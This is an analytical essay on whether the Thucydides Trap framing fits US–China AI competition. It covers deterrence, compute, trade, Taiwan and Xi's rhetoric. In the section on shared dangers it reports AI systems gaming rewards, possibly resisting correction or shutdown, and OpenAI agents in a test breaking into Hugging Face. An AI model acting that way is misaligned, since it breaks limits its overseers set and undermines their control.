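The danger grows when a government can't tell what its rival has built. In 1909 Britain could not be sure how fast Germany was building battleships, even though battleships are hard to hide. Kissinger and Allison point out that much of AI is conceptual and that outsiders can hardly observe its deployment. A government could therefore miss a rival's breakthrough or panic over one that never happened.

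*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026) distinguishes two questions that divide writers who expect a sudden shift from those who expect a gradual one. The first is whether AI is heading for superintelligence, which would bring greater changes than any earlier technology, or will make useful but uneven progress. The second is whether rivals can quickly imitate a breakthrough or whether catching up will become slower and more expensive.

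The case for acting early holds only if the leap is very large and the rival cannot copy it. If the leap is large but easy to copy, the country left behind is only briefly at a disadvantage. Levy's conditions for preventive war apply here, because a state has less reason to fight over a disadvantage it expects to be temporary. If progress is uneven, there may be no single moment when fighting would be worthwhile.

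INSEAD Knowledge expects that China would find it hard to catch up if the United States reached artificial general intelligence within about three years. But it notes that electricity took three or four decades to raise productivity, and that the gains from the internet are hard to see in the data. Ding also expects a gradual shift, based on his work on diffusion. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, argues that there is no finish line and that neither country can achieve true dominance in technology. It was responding to the Trump administration, whose July 2025 action plan was titled *Winning the AI Race*.

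Evidence from factories is less useful for predicting AI's military effects. An army or an intelligence agency does not have to wait for thousands of small firms to reorganise, and a single capable model could find weaknesses in an enemy's computer networks soon after it is trained. The economic effects of AI could therefore take decades while some military effects came quickly. The gradualists have the better case on national wealth, but preventive war depends on how leaders expect their chance of winning to change.

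Distillation is one of the ways Chinese companies have kept up, so it makes any American lead shorter and less frightening. If Washington stopped it and also cut off China's access to foreign chips, the lead from a future American breakthrough would last longer. That is the purpose of the policy, but it would also give China more reason to act before the breakthrough came.

A state can act early without attacking. The political scientist James Lee argues in *The Shadow of the Thucydides Trap after China's Fifth Plenum* (2026) that Sparta's mistake was to let Athens finish acquiring the means to keep rivals out of the Aegean. By then Athens was confident enough to refuse Sparta's terms. Lee concludes that the United States should invest in deterrence and alliances while it has time. His advice is about military power around Taiwan, not AI, but Britain did the same at sea after 1905, and it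 worked without a preventive war.

### Is China the rising power in AI?

The comparison assumes that China is gaining on the United States. Allison and Schmidt's forecasts can now be partly checked, because the five-year period they forecast ended in 2025. The "next decade" in *The Great Tech Rivalry* runs to 2031.

| Measure | Forecast | Late 2026 | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models | China passes the United States after about 2025 | The top three come from American companies; Chinese models are some months behind | United States |
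| Models anyone can download | No separate forecast | A Chinese model ranks first | China |
| Compute | Matters less than talent | A leading Chinese site has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest | United States |
| Advanced chips | The United States leads through the 2020s | Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best use more energy for the same work | United States |
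| Electricity | No forecast in the 2020 essay | China has plenty; the American grid is a bottleneck | China |
| Adoption | China has the advantage in putting AI to use | No shared measure | Unclear |

The 2020 forecast was wrong about model quality. In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third. China's position looks much stronger among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka found Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in first place. Companies that cannot afford the best American models, or do not want to depend on an American supplier, may care more about the open-weight ranking than about Artificial Analysis's.

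Schmidt has changed his view of which country is ahead more than once. In November 2024, at a Harvard forum that Allison moderated, he said the United States was falling behind China in the race for more powerful AI, which The Harvard Crimson (2024) described as a shift from his earlier position. Thirteen months later, he wrote in his *Time* article that American labs were still leading. If a former head of Google with access to both governments can change his mind this often, leaders should be careful about basing a decision to go to war on which country seems to be rising.

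The gap in compute is much wider than the gap in models. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate covers only these two sites, so it does not give China's total capacity. It also leaves out the chips that Chinese companies have been using abroad, which the new American rule is meant to stop them from using.

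Allison and Schmidt were right to expect an American lead in advanced chips, but they did not foresee how much it would matter. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt correct this by explaining that models improve predictably with more computing power, data and size, so a country that lacks chips cannot fully make up for the shortage with engineers. But DeepSeek says that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of its models (TechNode, December 2026). Running a finished model is easier than training a new one, so this shows that China can replace some American chips but not yet all.

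Chinese labs have stayed within months of the best models despite having much less computing power at home, partly by renting chips abroad. One unnamed American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, the improvement in Chinese models depends partly on American models and chips, and Washington could slow it. German shipyards and steelworks did not depend on Britain in this way.

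China has the advantage in electricity. Epoch AI agrees with Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt that China has abundant energy, and the latter three describe the two countries' strengths as mirror images, with the United States strong in chips and models and China in power and manufacturing. Which shortage matters more depends on how quickly each country can fix its own. A country with spare electricity can make up for worse chips by using more of them, but only if its factories can make enough, and Huawei's cannot yet.

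Adoption is the hardest to judge. According to INSEAD Knowledge, AI is spreading quickly in China because models are cheap and hundreds of millions of people already use apps such as WeChat and Alipay. Its figures suggest that the spread is uneven, since 83 per cent of Chinese generative AI tools came from six provinces. Fortune reported in December 2026 that a quarter of US businesses used AI, citing Census Bureau figures. Without a comparable Chinese survey, neither Ding's "diffusion deficit" nor the opposite claim can be confirmed.

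China has clearly risen over the longer period. Allison and Schmidt recalled that in 2015 American technology companies saw their Chinese competitors as third-tier, alongside French and German firms. Nobody would place them there now. But the Trap concerns a rising power that is closing the gap with a ruling power, and China can have risen a long way since 2015 without gaining on the United States today. If American companies keep adding compute faster than Chinese companies do, the United States, the ruling power, is pulling ahead in that area.

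Which government has reason to be afraid depends on how AI is expected to develop. Someone who expects decades of gradual change, decided by electricity and factories, can reasonably see China as the rising power and worry about American fear. Someone who expects a sudden breakthrough should look at compute and the best models, where the United States leads. China would then be in the position of Germany watching Russia's railways in 1914, and the strongest argument for a Trap in AI would imply that China, the supposed rising power, strikes first.

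## What does the framing leave out of the US–China rivalry?

Whichever country struck first would be attacking a state with nuclear weapons. None of the twelve wars on Allison's list was between two nuclear powers. Gao Zhikai, a professor at Soochow University in China, thinks the Trap therefore cannot be applied to the United States and China at all. In an interview about what he calls "inevitable peace", he told the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) that conclusions from conventional wars do not apply to two nuclear powers.

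### Do nuclear weapons cancel the Trap?

Gao is right that Allison's list contains very little evidence about nuclear powers. The Cold War is the only one of the sixteen cases in which both rivals had nuclear weapons, and it did not end in war.

Nuclear weapons also change what decides a dispute. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the 80,000 Hours podcast that contests between nuclear states depend less on the balance of power than on the "balance of nerves". The side that cares more about the issue, and will run a greater risk of nuclear war over it, tends to get its way. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, but the United States cannot force Russia to give in on the issues Russia cares about most. If Winter-Levy is right, overtaking a rival in GDP, warships or compute matters less than it did in 1914. Allison's case file records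 who was gaining on whom, but not how much risk each side would accept over a particular issue.

Gao goes too far in the other direction. He calls peace inevitable, but also says it depends on China having an unbeatable army and on Americans recognising this. If nuclear weapons already guaranteed peace, China's shipbuilding advantage, which Gao discusses with some pride, would hardly matter. Nuclear powers also sometimes fight each other. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, notes that India attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons during its 2025 war with Pakistan.

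Allison has acknowledged all of this. In the Carnegie Council interview *Graham Allison on "Destined for War"* (2017), he compared the two countries to Siamese twins, because neither could strangle the other without killing itself. In *The U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, Allison (2020) wrote that even a conventional attack on a nuclear superpower becomes "almost unthinkable", except in response to a threat to national survival. His examples include the American decisions not to fight Moscow over Hungary in 1956, Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Crimea in 2014.

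The exception for national survival is Allison's best answer to Gao. In the same chapter, Allison says that China regards Taiwan as an "existential challenge" and would go to war to avoid losing it, despite the risk of nuclear escalation. He therefore has least reason to rely on deterrence in the dispute most likely to start a war. This position is coherent but much narrower than the claim that power shifts usually end in war. Twelve wars between states without nuclear arsenals provide almost no evidence of how often the exception would apply.

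### Could AI weaken nuclear deterrence?

Deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula to show why. Let V be what an attacker would gain by disarming its rival, π the chance that the attack succeeds, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of the attack itself. Attacking is worthwhile only if V is larger than (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

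The table shows how large the gain would have to be if the attack itself costs 1.

| Chance of disarming the rival (π) | Gain needed if retaliation costs 100 | Gain needed if retaliation costs 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 910 | 1,810 |
| 50% | 102 | 202 |
| 90% | 12.2 | 23.3 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 3.0 |

Doubling the damage from retaliation roughly doubles the gain needed to justify an attack that will probably fail, but it makes little difference when success is nearly certain. The threat of severe damage keeps the peace only if an attacker expects to suffer it, so AI could weaken deterrence without making nuclear weapons any less destructive.

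Nikita Lalwani, who appeared with Winter-Levy on the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes three ways to take away a rival's ability to launch a second strike. A state could destroy every weapon at once, disable the networks that carry the order to launch, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever survived. Submarines are probably the hardest targets because they are designed to be quiet, the oceans are huge and noisy, and radar hardly penetrates seawater. An attacker that missed even one submarine could face retaliation with as many as 200 warheads.

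AI might help find submarines by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors. But the submarines' owners could respond with jamming and decoys, such as loudspeakers playing submarine sounds. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, the researcher Edward Geist thinks AI may even favour deception and act as a "fog of war machine". Fearon also believes countermeasures could defeat an AI-assisted first strike.

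*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a disarming strike could become feasible by the mid-2030s. In Pimpale's view, the obstacle has always been money. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. A country with a large lead in AI could automate much of the engineering and build interceptors, radar satellites and underwater drones far more cheaply than its rival could build missiles and submarines.

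Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold, but the $100,000 interceptor in his example would require a hundredfold cut. A tenfold cut would bring his $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. At the two rocket companies he examines, production accounts for 31 to 51 per cent of spending. Even if AI made all their research and administration free, their total costs would fall by only a half to two-thirds. The rest of the saving would have to come from production, which still needs technicians and materials.

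The sceptics' case is weaker if progress is very fast. Countermeasures take time, and Lalwani admits that a sudden leap in AI "could really change the calculus". But a president would still have to trust a machine to locate every Chinese weapon. The prospect of such a machine might do harm well before anyone built it because, as Pimpale points out, a government that feared for its deterrent might build more weapons, plan to launch them at the first warning or attack its rival's AI projects.

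AI could also weaken deterrence by changing how commanders make decisions. Kimball warns that it will leave them less time to think, and that people under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons, but Kimball says the nuclear states have yet to hold sustained talks on how each would put that into practice.

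Nuclear weapons are the largest omission from the Trap because they could change its main prediction. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect that as long as deterrence holds, even a big lead in AI will not let one country dominate the other. If AI broke deterrence, the pre-nuclear cases would become relevant again, and a shift in power would be at least as frightening as it was in 1914.

### Does trade keep the peace?

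Britain and Germany traded heavily and still went to war, so their case is often cited against the idea that trade prevents war. But Allison told the Carnegie Council in 2017 that the economic ties between America and China were "much thicker" than those between Britain and Germany. He argued that a war would leave Americans with nothing to buy at Walmart and Chinese factories with nobody to sell to.

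The Anglo-German case is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that trade helps prevent war. In July 1914 Germany hoped that Britain would stay neutral, which would have allowed much of their trade to continue, so the prospect of losing that trade could do little to restrain the decisions that started the war. Trade was also a weak restraint on Austria-Hungary and Russia, whose quarrel was over the Balkans.

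Total trade is also a poor measure of dependence. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, puts trade between the United States and China at more than $500 billion a year, roughly 2 per cent of the American economy. Neither country would collapse without most of those goods, but some of the cheapest are very hard to replace. The United States learned this in 2025, when it raised tariffs on China to 145 per cent and China restricted supplies of rare-earth magnets, which are used in products from cars to weapons. The two governments soon agreed to a truce.

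Commenting on this episode at Davos, Allison said that each country could now seriously harm the other, and that this had a stabilising effect (Xu, 2026, *Graham Allison Sees ‘Mutual Deterrence’ Stabilizing China-U.S. Relations*). America's counterpart to China's magnets is its control over advanced chips. Dependence was more one-sided before 1914, because Germany relied on British cables, insurance and finance far more than Britain relied on any German equivalent.

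Economic deterrence is less durable than nuclear deterrence, though, because each side is trying to depend less on the other. China is building its own chips, and the United States is looking for other sources of rare earths. A government that expects to lose its leverage has a reason to use it early, much like a declining power that would rather fight now than later.

Dependence can even cause a war. Japan relied on American oil in 1941, and it attacked a few months after the United States cut off the supply. This is one of Allison's sixteen cases, and it suggests that the risk of war depends on whether a country expects to keep getting what it needs. American and Chinese leaders have less reason to expect this than they did when Allison's book came out.

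Allison counts interdependence among the reasons for hope and would deny leaving it out, but the Trap itself does not distinguish between a country that can buy what it needs and one that is about to run short. This omission is serious, but less serious than that of nuclear weapons because the historical evidence on trade is mixed.

### Taiwan and the countries in between

Neither rival controls the whole supply chain for AI. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) explains that American companies such as Nvidia produce most advanced AI chips with TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands. ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Washington therefore needs other governments' help to keep the best chips from China, and those governments must consider their own trade with China.

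Third countries matter less in building the models themselves. Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, calls on Europe, Japan, Canada and others to lead on AI safety, since the two superpowers will not. But he also reports that the United States and China accounted for more than 70 per cent of global AI investment in 2025, and that most of the other countries rely on American technology companies. They can set rules for their own markets, but have much less influence over what the leading laboratories build.

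A war between the United States and China could start over Taiwan. In 1914 Austria-Hungary drew Germany into its quarrel with Serbia, and the German invasion of Belgium persuaded a divided British cabinet to fight. Taiwan could draw the United States into its dispute with China as Austria-Hungary drew in Germany, or a Chinese invasion of the island could persuade the United States to fight, as the invasion of Belgium persuaded Britain.

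Third parties are central to Allison's own account of how wars begin. In 2020 he asked whether Taiwan might become the "Sarajevo of the twenty-first century", and in January 2026 he still thought it was the most likely trigger for a war.

Describing Taiwan as a spark leaves out its own interests and plans. It has an elected government and voters who disagree about how to deal with China. Japan, South Korea and Australia would have to decide whether to join a war, and Allison acknowledges that nobody knows which of America's Asian allies would. Their choices could determine whether the United States fought at all, or whether China thought it could win.

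The dispute over Taiwan is also much older than China's rise. It dates from the Chinese civil war, whose losing side retreated to the island in 1949. A power shift cannot explain why China claims Taiwan, but it helps explain why the claim has become more dangerous. China backed down in a confrontation with the United States in 1996, then built missiles that could keep American aircraft carriers at a distance. By 2019, according to a *New York Times* report that Allison cites, the United States had lost eighteen straight Pentagon war games over the Taiwan Strait. The dispute is some of the best evidence for the Trap in the US–China rivalry, because it stayed the same while the balance of power changed.

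Diplomacy matters even when the balance of power does not change. Xu reports that Allison contrasts two episodes. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, US relations with China were very bad for a year. When Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, planned to pass through the United States, Washington and Beijing talked privately beforehand about how to keep the trip from becoming a crisis.

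The political scientist Joshua Rovner worries more about overconfidence. *The Real Thucydides Trap*, a summary of his 2026 essay by the Mexican university UDLAP, explains that Athens and Sparta had reached a fairly stable balance, with Athens strong at sea and Sparta on land. They fought because each thought it could win quickly without facing the other's main strength. Rovner sees the same hope in Chinese plans to paralyse American communications with attacks coordinated by AI, and in the Pentagon's plans for "blinding strikes". If both governments expected a short war over Taiwan, they could start a long one, regardless of which was rising.

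### Dangers that both countries share

In the Thucydides Trap, the main danger to each country comes from the other. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add a danger from the technology itself. A country racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could lose to its rival, end up at war with it, or win the race and then lose control of what it had built. They call any analysis that ignores this last risk "drastically incomplete".

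There is reason to expect a loss of control because developers do not know how to give an AI system exactly the goals they intend. They train it by rewarding good results, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. A much more capable system might resist correction, because being switched off would stop it from achieving almost any goal it had. Rendall and colleagues do not regard this outcome as certain. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043.

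In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite reports on the incident as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to get reward. No government ordered the attack, and a wider American lead over China would not have prevented it.

Accidents and misuse also threaten both countries. In his chapter for Perry World House, Miles Brundage describes a "flash war", in which automated weapons react to each other faster than people can intervene, much as trading programs did in the stock market crash of May 2010. He also expects AI to help terrorists and criminals carry out biological attacks and cyberattacks. He points out that neither the United States nor China has anything to gain if the other loses control of its AI.

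Shared danger made nuclear rivals more careful, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* shows why it may not do the same in an AI race. In a nuclear stand-off, a state that waits is fairly safe, because its rival has good reason to wait too. In an AI race, a state may face the same danger whether it waits or not. If building superintelligence as fast as possible carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster, whoever does it, a state that stops while its rival continues still faces that risk and also loses the race. Both states might prefer that everybody slowed down, yet each has a reason to keep going. The prospect of a worse disaster would not change this, because it would make stopping alone and racing worse by the same amount.

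This reasoning depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the first mover would gain complete dominance, which it would not if nuclear deterrence survived. The second is that the risk is the same whether one country races or both do. Rendall and colleagues think that competition leaves less time for safety research and tempts developers to cut corners. If so, even one country slowing down could make both safer.

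Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion in 2024, arguing that the United States should race to build a comfortable lead, then use part of it to make AI safe. This could work only if China did not react as the United States pulled ahead, and if Washington was willing to slow down once it was winning. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either condition would hold. Companies, not navies, build frontier AI, and according to Perry World House, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each reserved the right to relax their safeguards if competitors did.

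Allison names four "mega threats" that China and the United States will have to tackle together, starting with nuclear war, according to a review of *Destined for War* in Asia Times (2017). In 2023 he and Kissinger added AI to the list of things the two countries should jointly control. But he treats these dangers as reasons to escape the Trap, and they play no part in the theory. His case file has only two outcomes, war and no war, so the rivalry would count as a success if the two countries stayed at peace, even if one of them built an AI that nobody could control.

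One could keep the theory by treating AI as the rising power and humanity as the ruling one. Rendall and colleagues come close to this when they describe people and a powerful AI each fearing the other and having a reason to strike first. The logic might resemble that of Thucydides, but the theory would no longer be about China.

### Conflict below the level of war

The United States and China could do each other great harm without a war that meets the case file's threshold of 1,000 deaths a year. The publisher's description of *Destined for War*, reproduced by the bookseller Angus & Robertson, warns that a trade conflict or cyberattack "could soon escalate into all-out war". This treats a cyberattack as important mainly because it might lead to war, but one that shut down hospitals or a power grid would be a disaster even if nobody retaliated.

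Nuclear weapons may make this kind of conflict more common, a problem the political scientist Glenn Snyder called the stability–instability paradox. If both sides are sure that neither will risk a nuclear war, they may feel freer to attack each other in smaller ways. *Revisiting the stability–instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare* argues that a nuclear stalemate does not safely limit such fighting, because low-level aggression makes an unintended nuclear detonation more likely.

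The framing may leave out sabotage of AI projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hoped that the threat of sabotage would deter both countries from trying to dominate through AI. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a researcher at the RAND Corporation, replies that the threat is not credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and because there is no obvious point at which to attack.

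That is a good argument against relying on sabotage to stop a rival, but states may still attempt it. A government that only wanted to slow its rival could corrupt training data or disrupt a supplier, and might get away with it. Such operations can also make war more likely. As Rendall and colleagues note, a state might enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems, and both sides could then be confident of winning.

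The rivalry may do some of its damage without any attacks. The Lowy Institute thinks a slow breakdown is more plausible than a war, with weaker international institutions, incompatible technical standards and less cooperation on climate change. This outcome is harder to test for than a war, because institutions can decline for many reasons besides the rivalry.

Allison's defenders can reasonably say that a theory of war does not have to explain everything else. War is also easier to measure, since historians can count battle deaths, while governments hide most cyberattacks and sometimes do not notice them. Allison himself recognises that nuclear powers can still coerce smaller countries and fight each other through proxies, as they did in Vietnam. But he also makes the much bigger claim that the Trap is the best available lens for understanding the whole relationship between the United States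 and China. His case file classifies the Cold War as "no war", and it would classify forty years of blackouts, sabotage and proxy wars between the two countries the same way.

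## What happens when leaders adopt the framing?

In 2026 the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, used the phrase "Thucydides Trap" in front of Donald Trump three times: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. A decade earlier he had denied that the trap existed. Critics in both countries now worry less about whether the theory is accurate than about how it affects the people who repeat it.

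### How Xi came to use the phrase

Xi told an audience in Seattle in 2015 that there was "no such thing as the so-called Thucydides Trap in the world". But he also warned, as Kennedy reports, that major powers could create one through repeated strategic miscalculation. As late as 2022 a government spokesman said China had "never believed" in the Trap.

Smith and Zhang (2026) date the change to the following year in *Why China Weaponized the Thucydides Trap*, an article from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. They also quote China's ambassador telling scholars at Harvard in 2024 that Chinese culture offered "many inspirations for navigating around" the Trap.

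| Occasion | What Xi said about the Trap |
|---|---|
| Seattle, 2015 | It does not exist, but miscalculation can create one |
| Meeting with US senators, 2023 | Conflict is "not inevitable" |
| Talks with President Biden, 2024 | Raised the subject again |
| Beijing, 14 May 2026 | Asked whether the two countries could overcome it |
| Washington, 24 September 2026 | It "can be overcome" |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | It is "by no means destiny" and depends on what major powers choose |

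Smith and Zhang call this an about-face, which is a little strong. Xi already held in 2015 that leaders could bring a trap on themselves, and in Shenzhen he still said the outcome depended on their choices. The change is that he now calls this danger the Thucydides Trap, a name he used to reject. The day before he raised the question in Beijing, Botswana Daily News' *Why Xi rejects major-power rivalry in China-U.S. ties* (2026) was still quoting his earlier denial with approval.

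Official translations make Xi's wording look less consistent than it is. In the English versions, he said in September that the two countries could "overcome" the Trap and in November that they should try to "avoid" it. The Chinese text of the September speech and Cao and Deng's Shenzhen report, *习近平就大国如何正确相处提出4点看法* (2026), use the same verb, *kuayue*, which means to step or leap across. Xinhua's English report, *Xi makes four points on how major countries should get along* (2026), also omits the sentence about destiny, which is Xi's plainest rejection of fatalism.

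### How did Trump reply?

Xi asked in Beijing whether the two countries could "overcome the Thucydides Trap and create a new paradigm of major-country relations", according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Trump did not answer, and instead praised the children at the welcome ceremony, his long friendship with Xi and the business leaders he had brought, according to the Senate Democrats' transcript, *President Trump Holds a Bilat with Xi Jinping of China in Beijing* (2026).

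Trump responded later on Truth Social, where Good Morning America (2026) quotes him as writing that Xi had "very elegantly referred to the United States as perhaps being a declining nation". He said Xi meant the damage done under Biden. Xi's published remarks do not mention American decline, so Trump seems to have inferred it from the theory or from news coverage of it. The inference doesn't quite follow, because a rising power can gain on a ruling one while both grow. But Trump took a question about avoiding war as a comment on his country's rank, which suggests how the phrase "Thucydides Trap" sounds to an American president.

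In Shenzhen, Xi was speaking to Trump and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, at the first meeting of all three countries' leaders. He urged China, Russia and the United States to leap across the Trap together. Russia is neither the rising nor the ruling power in Allison's version of today's rivalry, so by November Xi was using the phrase to mean little more than conflict between great powers. According to Xinhua's longer Chinese report, Trump talked about nuclear proliferation and the need for dialogue, but again did not mention the Trap.

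So only one of the two presidents has really adopted the framing. New Lines Magazine's *Friend, Rival, Trap* (2026) argues that Trump nevertheless accepted something important in Beijing, a definition of China as a peer.

### An invitation or an accusation?

CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, presented Xi's question as an attempt to stabilise the relationship. His other remarks partly support this reading. In Beijing he proposed a relationship of "constructive strategic stability", based mainly on cooperation, with limited competition, manageable differences and a dependable peace. In Washington, according to Xinhua's *Xi's remarks at arrival ceremony at the White House* (2026), he said competition should be "a race of catching up with one another, not a wrestle".

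Gerui Wang (2026), in *How US and China can nimbly escape the Thucydides Trap*, takes the September remarks as a constructive offer. In Wang's view, two ambitious countries need not see each other's successes as threats to their existence, but goodwill is fragile unless institutions back it up. Wang Yong (2026) at Peking University, in *Responding to the "Three Questions of the Era"*, similarly answers Xi's question with a call for practical cooperation.

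Smith and Zhang interpret talk of a Trap as an accusation. Allison's theory attributes fear to the ruling power, so invoking the Trap can imply that American anxiety is the danger and that Washington has the larger duty to calm down. According to an article Smith and Zhang quote from *Global Times*, a nationalist Chinese newspaper, the problem starts "when the incumbent nation is afraid of its challenger". The Lowy Institute calls Xi's use of the phrase a "pre-emptive defence" because it assigns blame for any later conflict in advance.

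Naoto Saito, an analyst at the Daiwa Institute of Research, an economics and finance institute in Tokyo, reacted similarly to the foreign-policy specialists. In a note on the May summit, he wrote that he found the question quite provocative because he read it as portraying a rising China and a declining United States. He expected it to increase alarm about China in Congress, whatever Xi intended.

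The Beijing talks give the critics some support. Xi said that both leaders had to answer his questions together, which spreads the responsibility evenly. But in the same meeting he warned that mishandling Taiwan could lead to "clashes and even conflicts", and said that the American side must exercise "extra caution", without asking the same of China. Domino Theory, an online magazine, argued that the phrase was really about Taiwan. That may go too far, but Taiwan is the issue on which Xi attached conditions to his invitation. He can sincerely want to avoid a war and also want the United States to make most of the concessions.

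Smith and Zhang are more convincing when they argue that American tariffs, sanctions and export controls respond to what China does than when they guess at Xi's motives. They point out that Washington uses the same tools against Iran, Russia, North Korea and Cuba. Fear of being displaced cannot explain their use against Cuba. Their other example, India, is weaker. It is growing fast without causing much alarm abroad, but it is still so far behind the United States that the Trap would not yet predict American fear of it.

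*The Folly of the Thucydides Trap* (Yu, 2026) makes the harshest version of the accusation. Miles Yu, who directs the China Center at the Hudson Institute, another conservative think tank, argues that the theory excuses Chinese coercion as the natural behaviour of a rising power and suits a Communist Party that already believes history is on its side. But Yu misstates Allison's theory. He says it makes war inevitable and ignores peaceful transitions such as the American overtaking of Britain, which is one of Allison's own sixteen cases.

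### The Chinese case against the phrase

Some Chinese critics dislike the phrase as much as Heritage and Hudson do, but for nearly the opposite reason. Gao Zhikai argues that conclusions from conventional wars do not apply to nuclear powers. He told the news site ifeng.com (凤凰网) that he had refused to review the Chinese translation of *Destined for War* and turned down invitations to speak at events for Allison. Gao offers to debate Allison anywhere in the world.

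Gao worries mainly about the United States. He thinks Allison's book has deeply influenced its government, Congress, armed forces and intelligence agencies, where people now commonly believe that war with China is inevitable. He says this belief easily leads to another, that it is "better to fight early than late". If China will be stronger in ten years, an American who expects war anyway will want to fight now.

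Gao wants Allison to admit publicly that his cases were all conventional wars. He was not satisfied when Allison said at Davos in January 2026 that the United States and China could coexist. According to Gao, Allison was answering an awkward question about why Washington had accepted China as an equal if war was so likely. Gao says Allison still insisted that the Thucydidean logic was sound.

Yu thinks the phrase helps Beijing and Gao thinks it endangers Beijing, but both believe it could help cause a war. Yu warns that leaders who have convinced themselves war is inescapable will eventually act on that belief.

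### Can a warning cause the war it predicts?

Steve Chan has developed this idea at book length. The introduction to a roundtable on his book by DiCicco and colleagues compares the idea to the Heisenberg effect, in which measuring something disturbs it. Analysts who keep describing power transitions as dangerous may influence how leaders approach them, and so increase the danger. Ayşe Zarakol, a scholar of international relations at Cambridge, goes further, arguing that beliefs become social facts when enough people share them, with political consequences of their own, whether or not they were true to begin with.

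A prophecy of war fulfils itself only if several things happen in order. First, officials come to believe that war is likely. They then trust the rival's friendly gestures less and spend more on weapons, restrict trade or tighten their alliances. The rival concludes that they are preparing to fight, so it prepares too. Each side now has real evidence for a belief that began as a theory, and a crisis that might have passed becomes harder to settle.

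A small calculation shows when the belief alone could lead a government to attack. Suppose winning a war is worth 1 to a declining state, lasting peace is worth 0.5, and fighting subtracts c. The state has a 60 per cent chance of winning now and a 40 per cent chance later. War now is worth 0.6 − c. If the state waits, it gets 0.5 if peace lasts and 0.4 − c if war comes anyway. It attacks if it thinks the chance of a later war is above the level in the last column.

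| Cost of war (c) | War now | War later | Attacks if it puts the chance of a later war above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 50% |
| 1 | −0.4 | −0.6 | 82% |
| 5 | −4.4 | −4.6 | 96% |

If a war would do little damage, a government that came to think it "more likely than not", as Allison did in 2015, would be just over the threshold, which is the outcome Gao fears. But if the war would be ruinous, as Gao himself thinks a war with China would be, the government would have to be nearly certain it was coming to cross the threshold. The self-fulfilling argument is therefore weakest for a deliberate attack on a nuclear power. It is much stronger for less drastic measures, such as export controls or new missiles, which a government may adopt even if it thinks war fairly unlikely.

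Gao wants China to build an army that nobody can beat, but in this example that could make things worse. If it lowered the American chance of winning a later war from 40 to 20 per cent, the threshold for the less destructive war would fall from 50 to 33 per cent. Gao would answer that China is already too strong to attack. If he is right, further strength does not create the same temptation.

Allison has a good reply, which is that he issues the warning to prevent war. The calculation treats the chance of a later war as fixed, but he argues both that war is likely and that leaders can avert it. A leader who believes both claims has a reason to negotiate, because restraint now reduces the chance of war later. Only a leader who believes the first claim but not the second has a reason to strike, so the harm comes more from thinking war can't be averted than from thinking it is likely.

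Whether the warning works depends on whether people remember that war can be avoided or only that it is likely. A title like *Destined for War* does not help, but Xi's statement that the Trap is "by no means destiny" does. It is odd that critics who accuse Allison of fatalism see so little value in that statement.

### Fatalism before 1914

Germany before the First World War seems to bear out Gao's fear only in part. In December 1912 Moltke already thought war unavoidable and wanted it soon, yet Germany did not start one for another twenty months. His belief was not enough to start a war by itself, but it mattered once the July crisis had begun, because a general who thinks war must come anyway has little reason to help stop it.

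The belief that war was inevitable is also hard to separate from its causes. German generals were watching Russia build railways that would ruin their war plan. They might have wanted an early war even if nobody in Berlin had ever called it inevitable.

The prospect of war with the United States made two British leaders more cautious. Lord Salisbury feared such a war in 1896 and accepted arbitration. In 1904 the First Sea Lord, who expected Britain to lose, advised avoiding one. Salisbury believed a concession would reduce the danger, whereas Moltke did not believe anything would.

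### What evidence would settle it?

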